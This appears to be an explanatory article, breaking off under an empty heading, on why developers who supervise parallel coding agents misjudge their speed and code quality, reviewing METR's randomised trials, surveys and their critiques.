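# Why people supervising parallel coding agents misjudge their productivity and the quality of the output

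## What supervising several coding agents involves

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code with little step-by-step direction. Many software developers now supervise several agents in parallel, each on a separate task, and spend much of their time assigning work, answering questions and accepting or rejecting the results. Researchers disagree about how well these supervisors judge the speed they gain and the quality of the code they get back.

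*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example. A developer has three tickets, each a written request for one change to a program, and opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A session here is one continuing exchange with a coding tool, with its own task and history. One session builds a feature for the part of a website that users see, another fixes a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. Claude Code can give each session a separate copy of the project's files, which Anthropic calls a worktree, so that the sessions don't overwrite each other's work.

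After a while the server session stops with a question for the developer, such as whether a data import that keeps failing should abort or skip the faulty record. The other two sessions keep running while the developer answers. When the website session finishes, the developer looks at the result and asks for a dark theme.

Before any of this code joins the shared program, it normally goes through a pull request, a set of changes that someone submits for review. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the process on GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code. The author makes the changes on a branch, a line of work separate from the main code, and opens the request. Automatic tests then run the new code and check that it does what it should. In the next step, called code review, a reviewer reads the changed lines and comments on them. The author revises the changes, and someone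 merges the branch into the main code. When an agent has written the change, it can also open the pull request, and the supervisor has to review the code.

Anthropic's *Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (2026) announced a screen for supervising coding agents that lists every session a developer has running. Its headings include "Needs input", "Ready for review", "Working" and "Completed", and Anthropic advises users to review and merge a pull request when its number turns green. A smaller AI model writes the one-line summary beside each session. According to the same documentation, a short panel with the latest result or question is usually enough, so users don't need to open the full transcript. A supervisor can therefore rely on summaries of the work for much of the day.

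Older coding assistants left less room for supervising several at once because they needed a developer's continuous input. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "copilot" only for tools of this kind, which suggest the next lines or answer questions in a chat. An agent can move between files, run code and revise its own output after a single instruction. (GitHub's Copilot began as a copilot in this sense and now also runs as an agent.) One agent can also hand out work to others, and Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes this arrangement alongside sessions that a person starts and checks directly. In the studies of supervision, a person usually does the coordinating.

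### How experienced users run parallel sessions

The most detailed study of supervising several coding agents is by Long and colleagues, who interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft's research organisation in mid-June 2026. They recruited people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions at a time. Half were doctoral research interns, and the rest were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers. The interviewers asked each participant to share a screen and walk through a real project.

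On average, participants estimated that they did 45.3% of their coding in parallel sessions, 48.6% in a single session at a time and 6.1% without AI. Estimates varied widely, with three participants putting the parallel share at 80% or more. The researchers sought out heavy users, so these figures are a poor guide to developers in general.

Most participants worked with two to four sessions at once, and three was the most common number, reported by 8 of the 14. Each participant's maximum in an ordinary setup ranged from three to eight, although one also described giving small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions.

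An agent may need several minutes for a task, and participants started a second task to avoid waiting idly. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one of them said. Supervising the agents soon fills that time. Another participant, who ran five or six sessions at a time, was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

All 14 participants reported that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort of its own. Eleven divided the code or the tasks so that agents would not change each other's output. One found that reconciling overlapping work in the same project took longer than doing the tasks one by one would have. Seven kept written logs of decisions and outcomes because they lost track of what they had told each agent. One participant who relied on such files said, "I'm not looking at code."

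Ten of the 14 participants arranged their screens so they could see every session at a glance, and the other four switched between full screens. Supervisors needed to notice when an agent finished a task, asked for clarification, hit an error, or was unexpectedly delayed. Participants in both groups missed some of these signals, most often the requests for clarification and the errors, and would return to a session to find it stuck.

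The need to read the results also limits how many agents a person can supervise, and independent developers describe this limit in similar terms. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the programmer Willison (2025) was at first sceptical, because a person who can barely keep up with the output of one agent seems to gain little from a second. He later began running several, mostly for research, small maintenance jobs and work he had specified in detail, but he still reviews and merges only one significant change at a time. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Gergely Orosz in *New trend* that he had cut back on parallel agents: "it's only so much my mind can review!"

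### What "productive" can mean

A supervisor who reports being twice as productive may have any of several quantities in mind, and they need not move together.

Time per task is the simplest measure of productivity. Researchers usually report it as a percentage change, where minus means faster and plus means slower. The amount of code is easier to collect, since every project keeps a record of its changes, but it is harder to interpret. Kwa (2026), writing about how much code Anthropic's staff merge, points out that merging several times as much code does not mean doing that many times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. To draw any conclusion about research from the amount of code, he had to assume that the new lines were as good as the old ones and no wordier.

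Software is finished once it has been reviewed, merged and released to its users. Three agents can fill a queue of pull requests in an afternoon, but the amount of finished software doesn't change until someone works through the queue.

Value is the hardest to define. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined it as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". In its example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The gain in speed is large because the dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but the gain in value is small because the dashboard matters little to the project.

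In a note on how people change their mix of tasks, METR (2026) illustrates the difference with a numerical example. An engineer works eight hours a day and completes four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. If the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, the daily output is now four documents and eight pull requests.

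This person's productivity gain can be measured in three ways. The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, a gain of 50%. This second figure is the speed gain, which measures how much longer the tasks a person did with AI would have taken without it. The third measure, the value gain, depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so that each extra item of one kind adds less, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41%. In METR's other case, pull requests that took five hours each now take one, and the three figures differ much more.

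| Measure | Pull requests take half as long | Pull requests take a fifth as long |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the tasks of a day before AI | 33% | 67% |
| Value gain | 41% | 124% |
| Speed gain, on the tasks of a day with AI | 50% | 200% |

A person can report a threefold speed gain quite accurately while the value of their work has little more than doubled. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for work that someone takes on only because AI has made it quick. The more of this work a person does, the wider the gap between the gain in speed and the gain in value.

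The order of the three figures holds only if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI speeds up each kind of task. METR concedes that in practice people act on the speed-up they perceive, and that the order could reverse. If supervisors misjudge their speed, the error can therefore affect which tasks they choose as well as how they answer surveys.

### What "good code" can mean

Supervisors can misjudge quality in a similar way. Suppose the agent working on the server bug makes the import skip faulty records, and its pull request passes every test. Whether the tests pass is the easiest aspect of quality to observe, because supervisors can see it without reading any code.

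Code that passes the available automatic checks may still fail to meet the requirements. For example, the people who run the import may have needed a warning whenever it skipped a record, but nobody wrote a test for the warning. A defect that the checks miss is called a silent defect. Only a reviewer who knows what the import is for is likely to notice this one. The catch rate is the share of existing defects that a reviewer finds.

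Code can also do everything its users need and still be hard to maintain. If an agent pastes the same retry code into four files, the program works, but a developer who later changes the retry rule has to find all four copies. Willison says that someone reviewing unexpected code has to work out what the code is meant to do, whether the project needs it, and whether the approach suits the changes planned for later. The reviewer can't learn any of this from test results. Willison finds review much easier when he has chosen the approach and written the specification himself, which suggests that part of the work of checking an agent's code happens before the agent starts.

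### How researchers measure the effects

The most direct way to measure how AI affects task time is a randomised trial. In METR's (2026) trial, open-source developers described each task in advance, the task was randomly assigned to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long it took. Random assignment should spread hard tasks about equally between the two groups, so a difference in average time comes from the AI or from luck.

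A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. For example, a hypothetical trial might estimate that AI cut task time by 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 25% cut to a 5% increase. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes no change, so the trial doesn't establish whether AI saved time.

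A confidence interval does not account for selection effects, the distortions that arise when a study includes the wrong people or tasks. If the developers who expect the most from AI refuse to join a trial because they must do half their work without it, the trial measures only the remaining developers. A larger sample drawn the same way will not remove this bias.

When researchers can't randomly assign AI use, they often make a difference-in-differences comparison. For example, if projects that adopt agents go from 100 to 150 merged pull requests a month, while similar projects without agents go from 100 to 120, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 30 pull requests a month. This estimate is right only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without agents, which may not hold if teams adopt agents because they are about to work harder anyway. *A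 Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) discusses such research on open-source projects that adopted agents at different times, and it treats speed and code quality as separate outcomes.

### Four views of the problem

In his newsletter for software engineers, Orosz asked whether parallel agents will make engineers more productive or only make them feel more productive. The answers fall into four views, and a person can hold more than one.

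One view is that developers cannot tell how fast they are. Its main support is a 2025 METR trial that compared developers' own estimates with their recorded times. Others argue that the gains are real and that experiments miss them because the people and tasks with the most to gain stay out of the trials. The two views differ on whether people can account for their own hours when several agents are running, and whether researchers can do it any better. They also lead to different expectations about finished output. If the gains are real, more code should eventually lead to more software in use.

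The other two views concern checking. One is that people stop checking automation that usually works, even when they mean to keep checking, so they miss defects without knowing it. The other is that supervisors can keep checking reliably if they have better planning, clearer displays and firmer rules about what a person must read. Long and colleagues built a tool along these lines and tested it in a controlled experiment with 16 developers. The dispute is over how many defects supervisors miss while feeling sure of the code, and how many agents one person can oversee before their checking becomes unreliable.

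## The view that developers cannot tell how fast they are

Most people know roughly how long a piece of work took them. To know how much time AI saved, they also need to know how long the same work would have taken without it, which nobody can observe. The first of the four views is that developers guess this so badly that their reports of saved time are poor evidence, even when they are experts who have just done the work.

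*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial behind this view, which METR ran from February to June 2025. The tools in the trial are long out of date. Participants mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, and did most of the tasks in February and March. They sometimes had more than one task open, but the researchers did not set out to study people supervising several agents. The trial matters today mainly because the researchers collected both the developers' opinions and their working times.

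### How the trial worked

The 16 participants regularly contributed to open-source projects and had, on average, five years of experience with their project. The projects were about ten years old, had more than a million lines of code and set high standards for new contributions.

Each developer first listed work the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split if possible into tasks of two hours or less. For each task, they wrote down how long they expected it to take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. If AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI.

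The developers then worked through their tasks in whatever order they preferred, usually recording their screens. They opened a pull request for each task and made the changes that reviewers asked for. They logged their active working time before and after the review, so time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. METR paid them $150 an hour. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average.

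In one of these tasks, a function that splits text into sentences was treating each extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the developer to work without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes. The developer fixed the bug only once, so nobody can say how long it would have taken with AI, and the trial can compare only averages over many tasks.

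Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or pull requests instead, but such counts can also rise when developers split the same work into smaller requests. Listing the tasks before the coin flip avoids such problems.

Random assignment still left slightly harder tasks in the AI-allowed group. The developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, a method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another constant:

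log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the recorded time for a task, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for difficulty. AI equals 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β measures the difference between tasks with and without AI allowed, at the same forecast difficulty, and e^β − 1 gives the percentage change in task time. β was about 0.17, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. METR gives a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Without the correction for difficulty, the increase would have been 34%.

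### The gap between estimate and record

Before the coin flips, the developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut task time by 24%. In an exit survey after the trial, each developer gave a single figure for how AI had changed their speed across all their tasks, such as 2 for twice as fast or 0.5 for twice as slow. On average, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. These experts received a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer, but their predictions were further off than the developers'.

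| Who judged, and when | Change in task time | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers, forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers, self-estimate after the tasks | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Recorded times | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers' self-estimate is more striking than their wrong forecast. People often expect new tools to help more than they do, but these developers had spent many hours on the tasks between the forecast and the self-estimate, and their opinion moved by only four percentage points.

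The developers were wrong about whether AI saved time overall, but they could rank their tasks quite well. Tasks they expected to take longer tended to do so, and the correlation between forecast and recorded time was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it (1 would be a perfect match). They also had some sense of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the tasks with the largest forecast savings, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings shrank.

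The recorded times also came from the developers themselves, so the researchers checked the logs against the length of the screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, the logs gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings 25%. Developers can evidently log their hours on a task and still misjudge how many hours AI saved them. Logging becomes harder when several agents run at once, which a later section covers.

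Another reason to think the misjudgement was real is that the trial made AI optional. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, and the average effect should then have been no worse than zero. The developers mostly kept using it, so either they did not notice the slowdown or they had some other reason to accept it.

Developers may have overestimated their speed because AI made the work easier. One participant said that tasks with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. Becker and colleagues treat this explanation as unproven. Easier work would explain why developers kept using AI, but it would not make their answers to the exit survey correct, because the survey asked specifically about time. If people judge time partly by effort, they could keep overestimating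 how much time they save with a tool that makes work pleasant, however fast the tool becomes.

### Where the time went

The researchers paid people to watch 143 hours of screen recordings and label the developers' activity to within about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings and those that disagreed with the logged times, the researchers had 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it (about 4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning up its output (about 9%). They were also idle, with nothing happening on the screen, for a somewhat larger share of the time. One developer mentioned going on Twitter while the AI worked.

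*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) attributes the slowdown to reviewing, debugging and integrating AI code. The recordings support this only in part. If a task takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100, reviewing takes about 11 minutes (9%) and waiting about 5 (4%). Together these are less than the 19 extra minutes. Prompting, idling and other work must account for the rest, as well as for the time the developers saved on coding. The calculation is rough, because the researchers labelled the shorter recordings first and many developers did not record the small changes they made after a review.

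Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first is over-optimism, since people who overrate a tool will use it where it doesn't help. The second is familiarity with the work, since developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew well. The third is the size and complexity of the projects, which developers said AI handled badly. The fourth is the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One "wasted at least an hour" on a problem with AI before discarding the changes and solving it by hand. The fifth is that the AI lacked knowledge the developers had in their heads, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay to support older data.

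They found evidence against six others:

- Unfamiliar software does not explain the result, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer.
- Cheating was rare, with 3 instances in 54 recordings of tasks where AI was off limits.
- Developers who finished every task they had committed to still showed a slowdown of 21%, so abandoned tasks are an unlikely cause.
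- The developers mostly used the leading models of the time.
- Other ways of measuring time and other statistical models gave similar results.

The evidence on the remaining ten explanations is unclear. One of them, that AI led developers to do more than the task required, bears directly on the misjudgement. If it is right, some of the extra time went into extra work, and developers were less mistaken than they appear in feeling that they had gained something. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. The survey answers count against this explanation, because the developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the rest. All these comparisons split an already small sample, and the researchers describe them as speculative.

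### Why the error could outlast the slowdown

The evidence that developers misjudge how AI affects their speed is stronger than the evidence that AI slows them down. In a note on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said its staff considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". They thought of titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but led with the slowdown because they had measured it and did not want to play down a result that conflicted with their own expectations about AI.

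It is safer to conclude that the developers overestimated AI's help than that AI slowed them down. At the lower end of the confidence interval, AI lengthened tasks by only 2%, but the developers' estimate that it had shortened them by 20% would still be wrong by 22 percentage points.

The error could also persist with tools that do save time. Suppose a newer agent cuts task time by 15% but its users believe the cut is 40%. They would overestimate the saving by 25 percentage points. METR's later experiments suggest that AI probably speeds such developers up now, but a speed-up alone doesn't show whether people have become better at estimating it.

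Lobentanzer describes a real case of this kind, a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their conversations with patients. Heavier use of the tool was associated with slightly less time spent on documentation, about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each ten-point rise in use. Although 86.5% of the physicians believed that their documentation time had fallen, their beliefs were unrelated overall to the measured change in their own time.

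Developers sometimes underestimate their gains, too. In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, which Lobentanzer also reviews, freelance programmers built a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. They all had the same small, self-contained task, unlike maintenance work on a ten-year-old project. This evidence better supports the view that developers cannot tell how fast they are than the narrower claim that they always overestimate. Because they err in both directions, nobody can correct a self-estimate by subtracting a standard amount.

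### Objections to the trial

The study had only sixteen developers, and they were not a random sample of the profession. Becker and colleagues reply that they randomised the 246 tasks, and that the uncertainty remains similar when they account for similarities between tasks done by the same developer. A stricter method, which also treats the choice of developers as random, gives a somewhat wider interval. Since the reported interval begins at only +2%, a wider one might well include no change. The objection therefore casts some doubt on the slowdown, but much less on the gap between the developers' estimates and their recorded times.

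The size of the slowdown also depends on the type of average. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed the public data and found an increase of 19% in the typical time per task, measured proportionally, and 24% in total hours. One average can show a slowdown while the other shows a speedup. If AI lengthens a short task from 10 minutes to 15 and shortens a long one from 200 to 180, the typical task takes 16% longer while total time falls by 7%. In METR's data both averages show a slowdown, so the developers' self-estimate is wrong on either.

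Lijo also asked on what share of tasks AI saved time. The data allow any answer from 3% to 82%, because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without. A participant who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain steps, such as when a developer saves a set of changes) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI, and may have been right. The trial shows that the developers were wrong on average, but not which of their individual memories were wrong.

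A common objection is that the developers lacked experience with the tool. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and METR's training was a 30-minute call and occasional tips. Willison (2025) suggested that AI tools have a steep learning curve, in which case a trial full of beginners would reveal little about skilled users. But Becker and colleagues found that developers with earlier Cursor experience slowed down about as much as the others, and that leaving out each person's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference.

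The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told the researchers that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours, more than they had first reported. This participant had slowed down with AI, and with both included, the apparent gain fell to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether much longer practice helps, and a learning curve wouldn't explain why the developers thought AI had already made them faster.

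The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that Quentin Anthony, one of four developers in the trial who sped up with AI, cut his task time by 38%. He attributed the others' results not to a lack of skill but to the way developers approach language models, which they call tools but "treat more like a magic bullet". His explanation is consistent with the experience of the participant who spent an hour on a failed attempt with AI before starting again by hand. The 38% figure is uncertain because each developer completed only about 15 tasks, split between the two conditions.

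The projects were unusual too, as the researchers and their critics largely agree. The researchers wrote that their results are consistent with large gains in small new projects or in code that a developer doesn't know. The tasks were also shorter than much of the participants' normal work. The 19% slowdown therefore can't be assumed to apply in other settings. METR's staff expected the misjudgement to carry over, but they had tested only one group, so checking this would take studies of other people and tools.

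The self-estimate is the weakest part of the evidence for misjudgement. The developers gave one overall number at the end, and their exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after their last task. Some may have reported their general opinion of AI instead of remembering the tasks. The recruitment material could also have encouraged a favourable answer, since it described a test of how effective AI tools are and the application link contained "ai-speedup". Asking after every task would have better tested whether people can feel a slowdown while they work. However, surveys of AI productivity usually ask for the same kind of overall impression, so the trial still gives reason for caution about them.

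### Perceived and objective results across the literature

The trial is one study of one group, so it helps to know whether opinions are also rosier than measurements in other studies. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants published from 2023 onwards. To compare opinions with measurements, they extracted 167 separate results from the 27 that explicitly examined productivity. They classed each result as positive, negative, neutral or mixed, and noted whether it came from people's perceptions or from an objective measure, such as recorded time or the number of pull requests.

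| Type of result | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| Objective | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 77 |

Perceived results were more often positive than objective results, which were about twice as likely to be negative. The difference was statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the test exploratory because many papers contributed several results, which are not independent of one another.

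Part of the difference may come from the wording of surveys. In many of them, developers say whether they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, so such a survey can hardly produce a clearly negative result. Papers also measure different things. The review found 187 measures of productivity, and a typical paper used only five. A perceived result in one paper may therefore be about speed, while an objective result in another is about the number of bugs.

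For these reasons the 17-point difference does not measure how far developers overrate their speed. Only studies that compare the same people's beliefs with their own records, as Becker and colleagues did, can show that. More than half of the review's objective results were positive, so it also does not support the idea that AI usually slows developers down. Of the eight results on what developers thought of the AI itself, such as how accurate it was, five were negative. Many developers apparently distrust the tool's output but still believe it makes them faster.

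## The view that the gains are real and experiments miss them

Developers who believe that AI makes them faster may now be right. Coding agents improved quickly after METR's first trial, and some researchers and developers argue that the productivity gains are already large. On this view, trials find small gains or none because they don't include the people and tasks that benefit most.

*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* is by a participant in the first trial who worked on the code of the online forum LessWrong. The participant could accept that AI had slowed them down in early 2025 but found a slowdown "much much harder to believe now", because later models needed far less guidance.

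Several other findings suggest real gains. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes a field experiment at three organisations by Cui and colleagues, who found a gain about half as large as the one in the GitHub Copilot trial. Less experienced developers gained most. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents have plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve. In a METR survey, technical workers' median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

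This evidence is inconclusive because Cui and colleagues studied older tools, Kwa had to assume that the extra code was as good as the old code, and the survey answers are self-estimates. A randomised trial with recent agents would be better evidence, and METR began one in August 2025.

### METR's second experiment

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported data from 57 developers who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories (a repository holds a project's files and history). Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of open-source projects, some smaller and newer. The median developer had ten years of experience.

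The procedure was much the same as in the first trial, but by then more open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Group | Change in task time | Confidence interval | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
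| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

A minus sign means less time, so AI reduced task time in both of the later estimates. The original post confusingly describes the first as "a speedup of -18%", which a reader could easily take for a slowdown. Cutting task time by 18% means working about 1.2 times as fast.

Both of the later intervals include zero change, so neither result establishes that AI saved time. The intervals also limit how large the saving could have been on the tasks in the experiment. At the most favourable end of the interval for returning developers, a 100-minute task would take 62 minutes with AI, about 1.6 times as fast. Anyone who thinks these developers had doubled their speed therefore has to argue that most of the gain came on work the experiment didn't include.

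The change from +19% to −18% is weak evidence of AI's progress over a few months, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second only the ten who came back, on different tasks and for less pay. Results also vary between studies for reasons unrelated to the tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* re-analysed the first trial on the assumption that the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeats of the trial could give anything from 55% less time to 193% more, even if AI had not improved.

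Lijo found that the choice of average matters in the second experiment too. For returning developers, the typical time per task fell by 18%, but total hours fell by 25%. Larger savings on longer tasks would produce this pattern. But Lijo counted only nine returning developers and drew no further conclusion from them.

METR has described the result with varying confidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". In the original post, METR calls the same data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, and bases its belief that developers are now faster partly on conversations with participants. In *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), Rob Bowley objects to posts that present an 18% productivity boost as METR's finding, because METR itself considered the data too compromised to give a reliable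 answer.

### How the experiment could miss the gains

The experiment's main problem was that more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to join and others dropped out. METR (2026) concluded that the experiment was missing the developers who expected the most from AI. If their optimism is justified, the experiment underestimated how much time AI saves.

Developers who did join could still keep tasks out of the experiment. When METR asked, 30% to 50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld could be much smaller than the share of developers who withheld them. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

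A single task of this kind can make a large difference. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each without AI, and AI shortens each of them by 4%. A tenth task takes 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer submits only the first nine, the experiment will measure a saving of 4%. Across all ten tasks, total time falls from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of 49%. Even the geometric mean of the task times, which gives the long task no extra weight, falls by 23%.

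But the 2 and 20 hours are a developer's guesses, so the argument that the experiment missed large gains relies partly on the kind of judgement that the previous view calls into question. There is some reason to trust the direction of the guesses. In the first trial, developers slowed down least on the tasks where they expected the largest savings, so the tasks they now withhold probably benefit more than the ones they submit, though how much more is unknown. METR adds that the missing developers and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

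Lower pay probably made both problems worse. METR paid $50 an hour in the second experiment, down from $150, so developers had less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks the refusals were mainly caused by higher expectations of AI, and that the pay cut contributed less. If the lower rate kept keen AI users away, it also made the measured time saving too small.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, which probably hides some of the gain as well. For example, a developer working by hand might fix a bug that turns out to be easy and give up on one that looked equally hard but needs days of work. Only the short time then enters the average for work without AI. Adjusting for forecast difficulty doesn't correct this, because both bugs had the same forecast. One developer finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI, so the researchers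 had no times to compare with that developer's work with AI.

Timing errors could push the estimate either way. Some participants found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent and the next 30 on another project while it finishes. If the same task takes 40 minutes by hand, logging all 40 minutes would show no time saved, while logging only the first 10 would show a fourfold speedup. METR considered this less serious than the missing people and tasks, though the problem grows with the number of agents a person runs.

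Some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work, including the amount of documentation and the number of tests, differed depending on whether they had used AI. Time spent writing extra tests with AI would make the measured time saving too small, while accepting worse code would make it too large. Developers also said that when they had agents, they chose different kinds of tasks to make use of what agents do well. Outside the experiment, this may speed them up more than METR measured, but the value of their work might not increase as much as their speed.

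METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. The refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work all support this, but timing errors and differences in quality leave some doubt, since either could have made AI look better than it was.

### What a refusal to work without AI shows

Some writers treat the refusals as evidence of large gains. *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026), a blog post, stresses that developers turned down paid programming because they would have had to do some of it without AI. It argues that the experiment had already filtered out the people AI speeds up most. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models how much human effort AI-assisted work requires, infers from the refusals that the value of AI is real but varies with the novelty of the work.

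A developer's refusal to take part shows that they value the tool. Developers who refused gave up $50 an hour for work on projects of their own choosing, which would be hard to explain if AI did nothing for them. But their decision reflects everything they like about using AI and everything they dislike about the experiment, including the chore of listing tasks and logging hours, so it can't be used to measure how much time AI saves. Most developers in the first trial also chose to keep using Cursor, even though their tasks had taken longer with AI on average.

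The reasons developers gave in the second experiment are also mixed. One developer, whom METR had invited back from the first trial, was torn about joining because "I really like using AI!" Another compared working by hand to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber. A car is usually both faster and less tiring than walking, so the developer could have meant speed, ease or both.

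A developer who has spent months directing agents may also have become slower at writing code by hand. The difference between working with and without AI would then grow even if the agents stayed the same, and the developer would have good reason to avoid the no-AI tasks. The difference would be real for that person today, but it would overstate how much faster they are than before they started using AI.

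### A comparison of two models on one task

METR has proposed shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It has also proposed assigning each person to use AI for all of their tasks or for none, so that nobody can withhold individual tasks to avoid doing them by hand. But more people might then refuse to join, and the experiment would be less able to detect an effect of a given size. Bowley doubts that anyone can still design a practical controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI.

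*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests dropping the no-AI condition. Researchers would estimate how long a task takes without AI, then time a person doing it with the latest agent. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which would take a programmer an estimated 80 hours without AI. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that average an hour each with AI would cost roughly $10,000. Developers would have no reason to refuse to take part, but the results would be only as good as the estimates of how long the tasks take without AI.

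METR chose a different comparison, in which everyone uses AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, METR, 30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had the same task of making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing AI model.) METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

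Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the performance that participants using Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8 times. This figure comes from the hours people worked and the performance they reached, so nobody had to guess how long the task would have taken with the other model.

The design also avoids the main distortions in the second experiment, because nobody had to give up AI or was able to hold back the tasks on which it would help most.

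However, the pilot compares two models and does not measure the gain over working without AI. Its 1.8-fold speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 is compatible with very different gains. If people with Opus 4.6 do this task 1.5 times as fast as people without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8). If Opus 4.6 instead slows people to 0.8 times their speed without AI, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.4 times as fast.

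The 1.8 also refers to the time needed to reach one level of performance, so people with Fable 5 didn't necessarily finish the eight hours with a script 1.8 times as fast as everyone else's. The easiest improvements to a script often come first, so twice as much work rarely makes it twice as fast. The task also suits agents unusually well, because an agent can run the script and see whether a change helped. The maintainers in METR's first trial often had to decide whether a change fitted a large project with a long history, which no single number could measure.

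### A newer model in ordinary work

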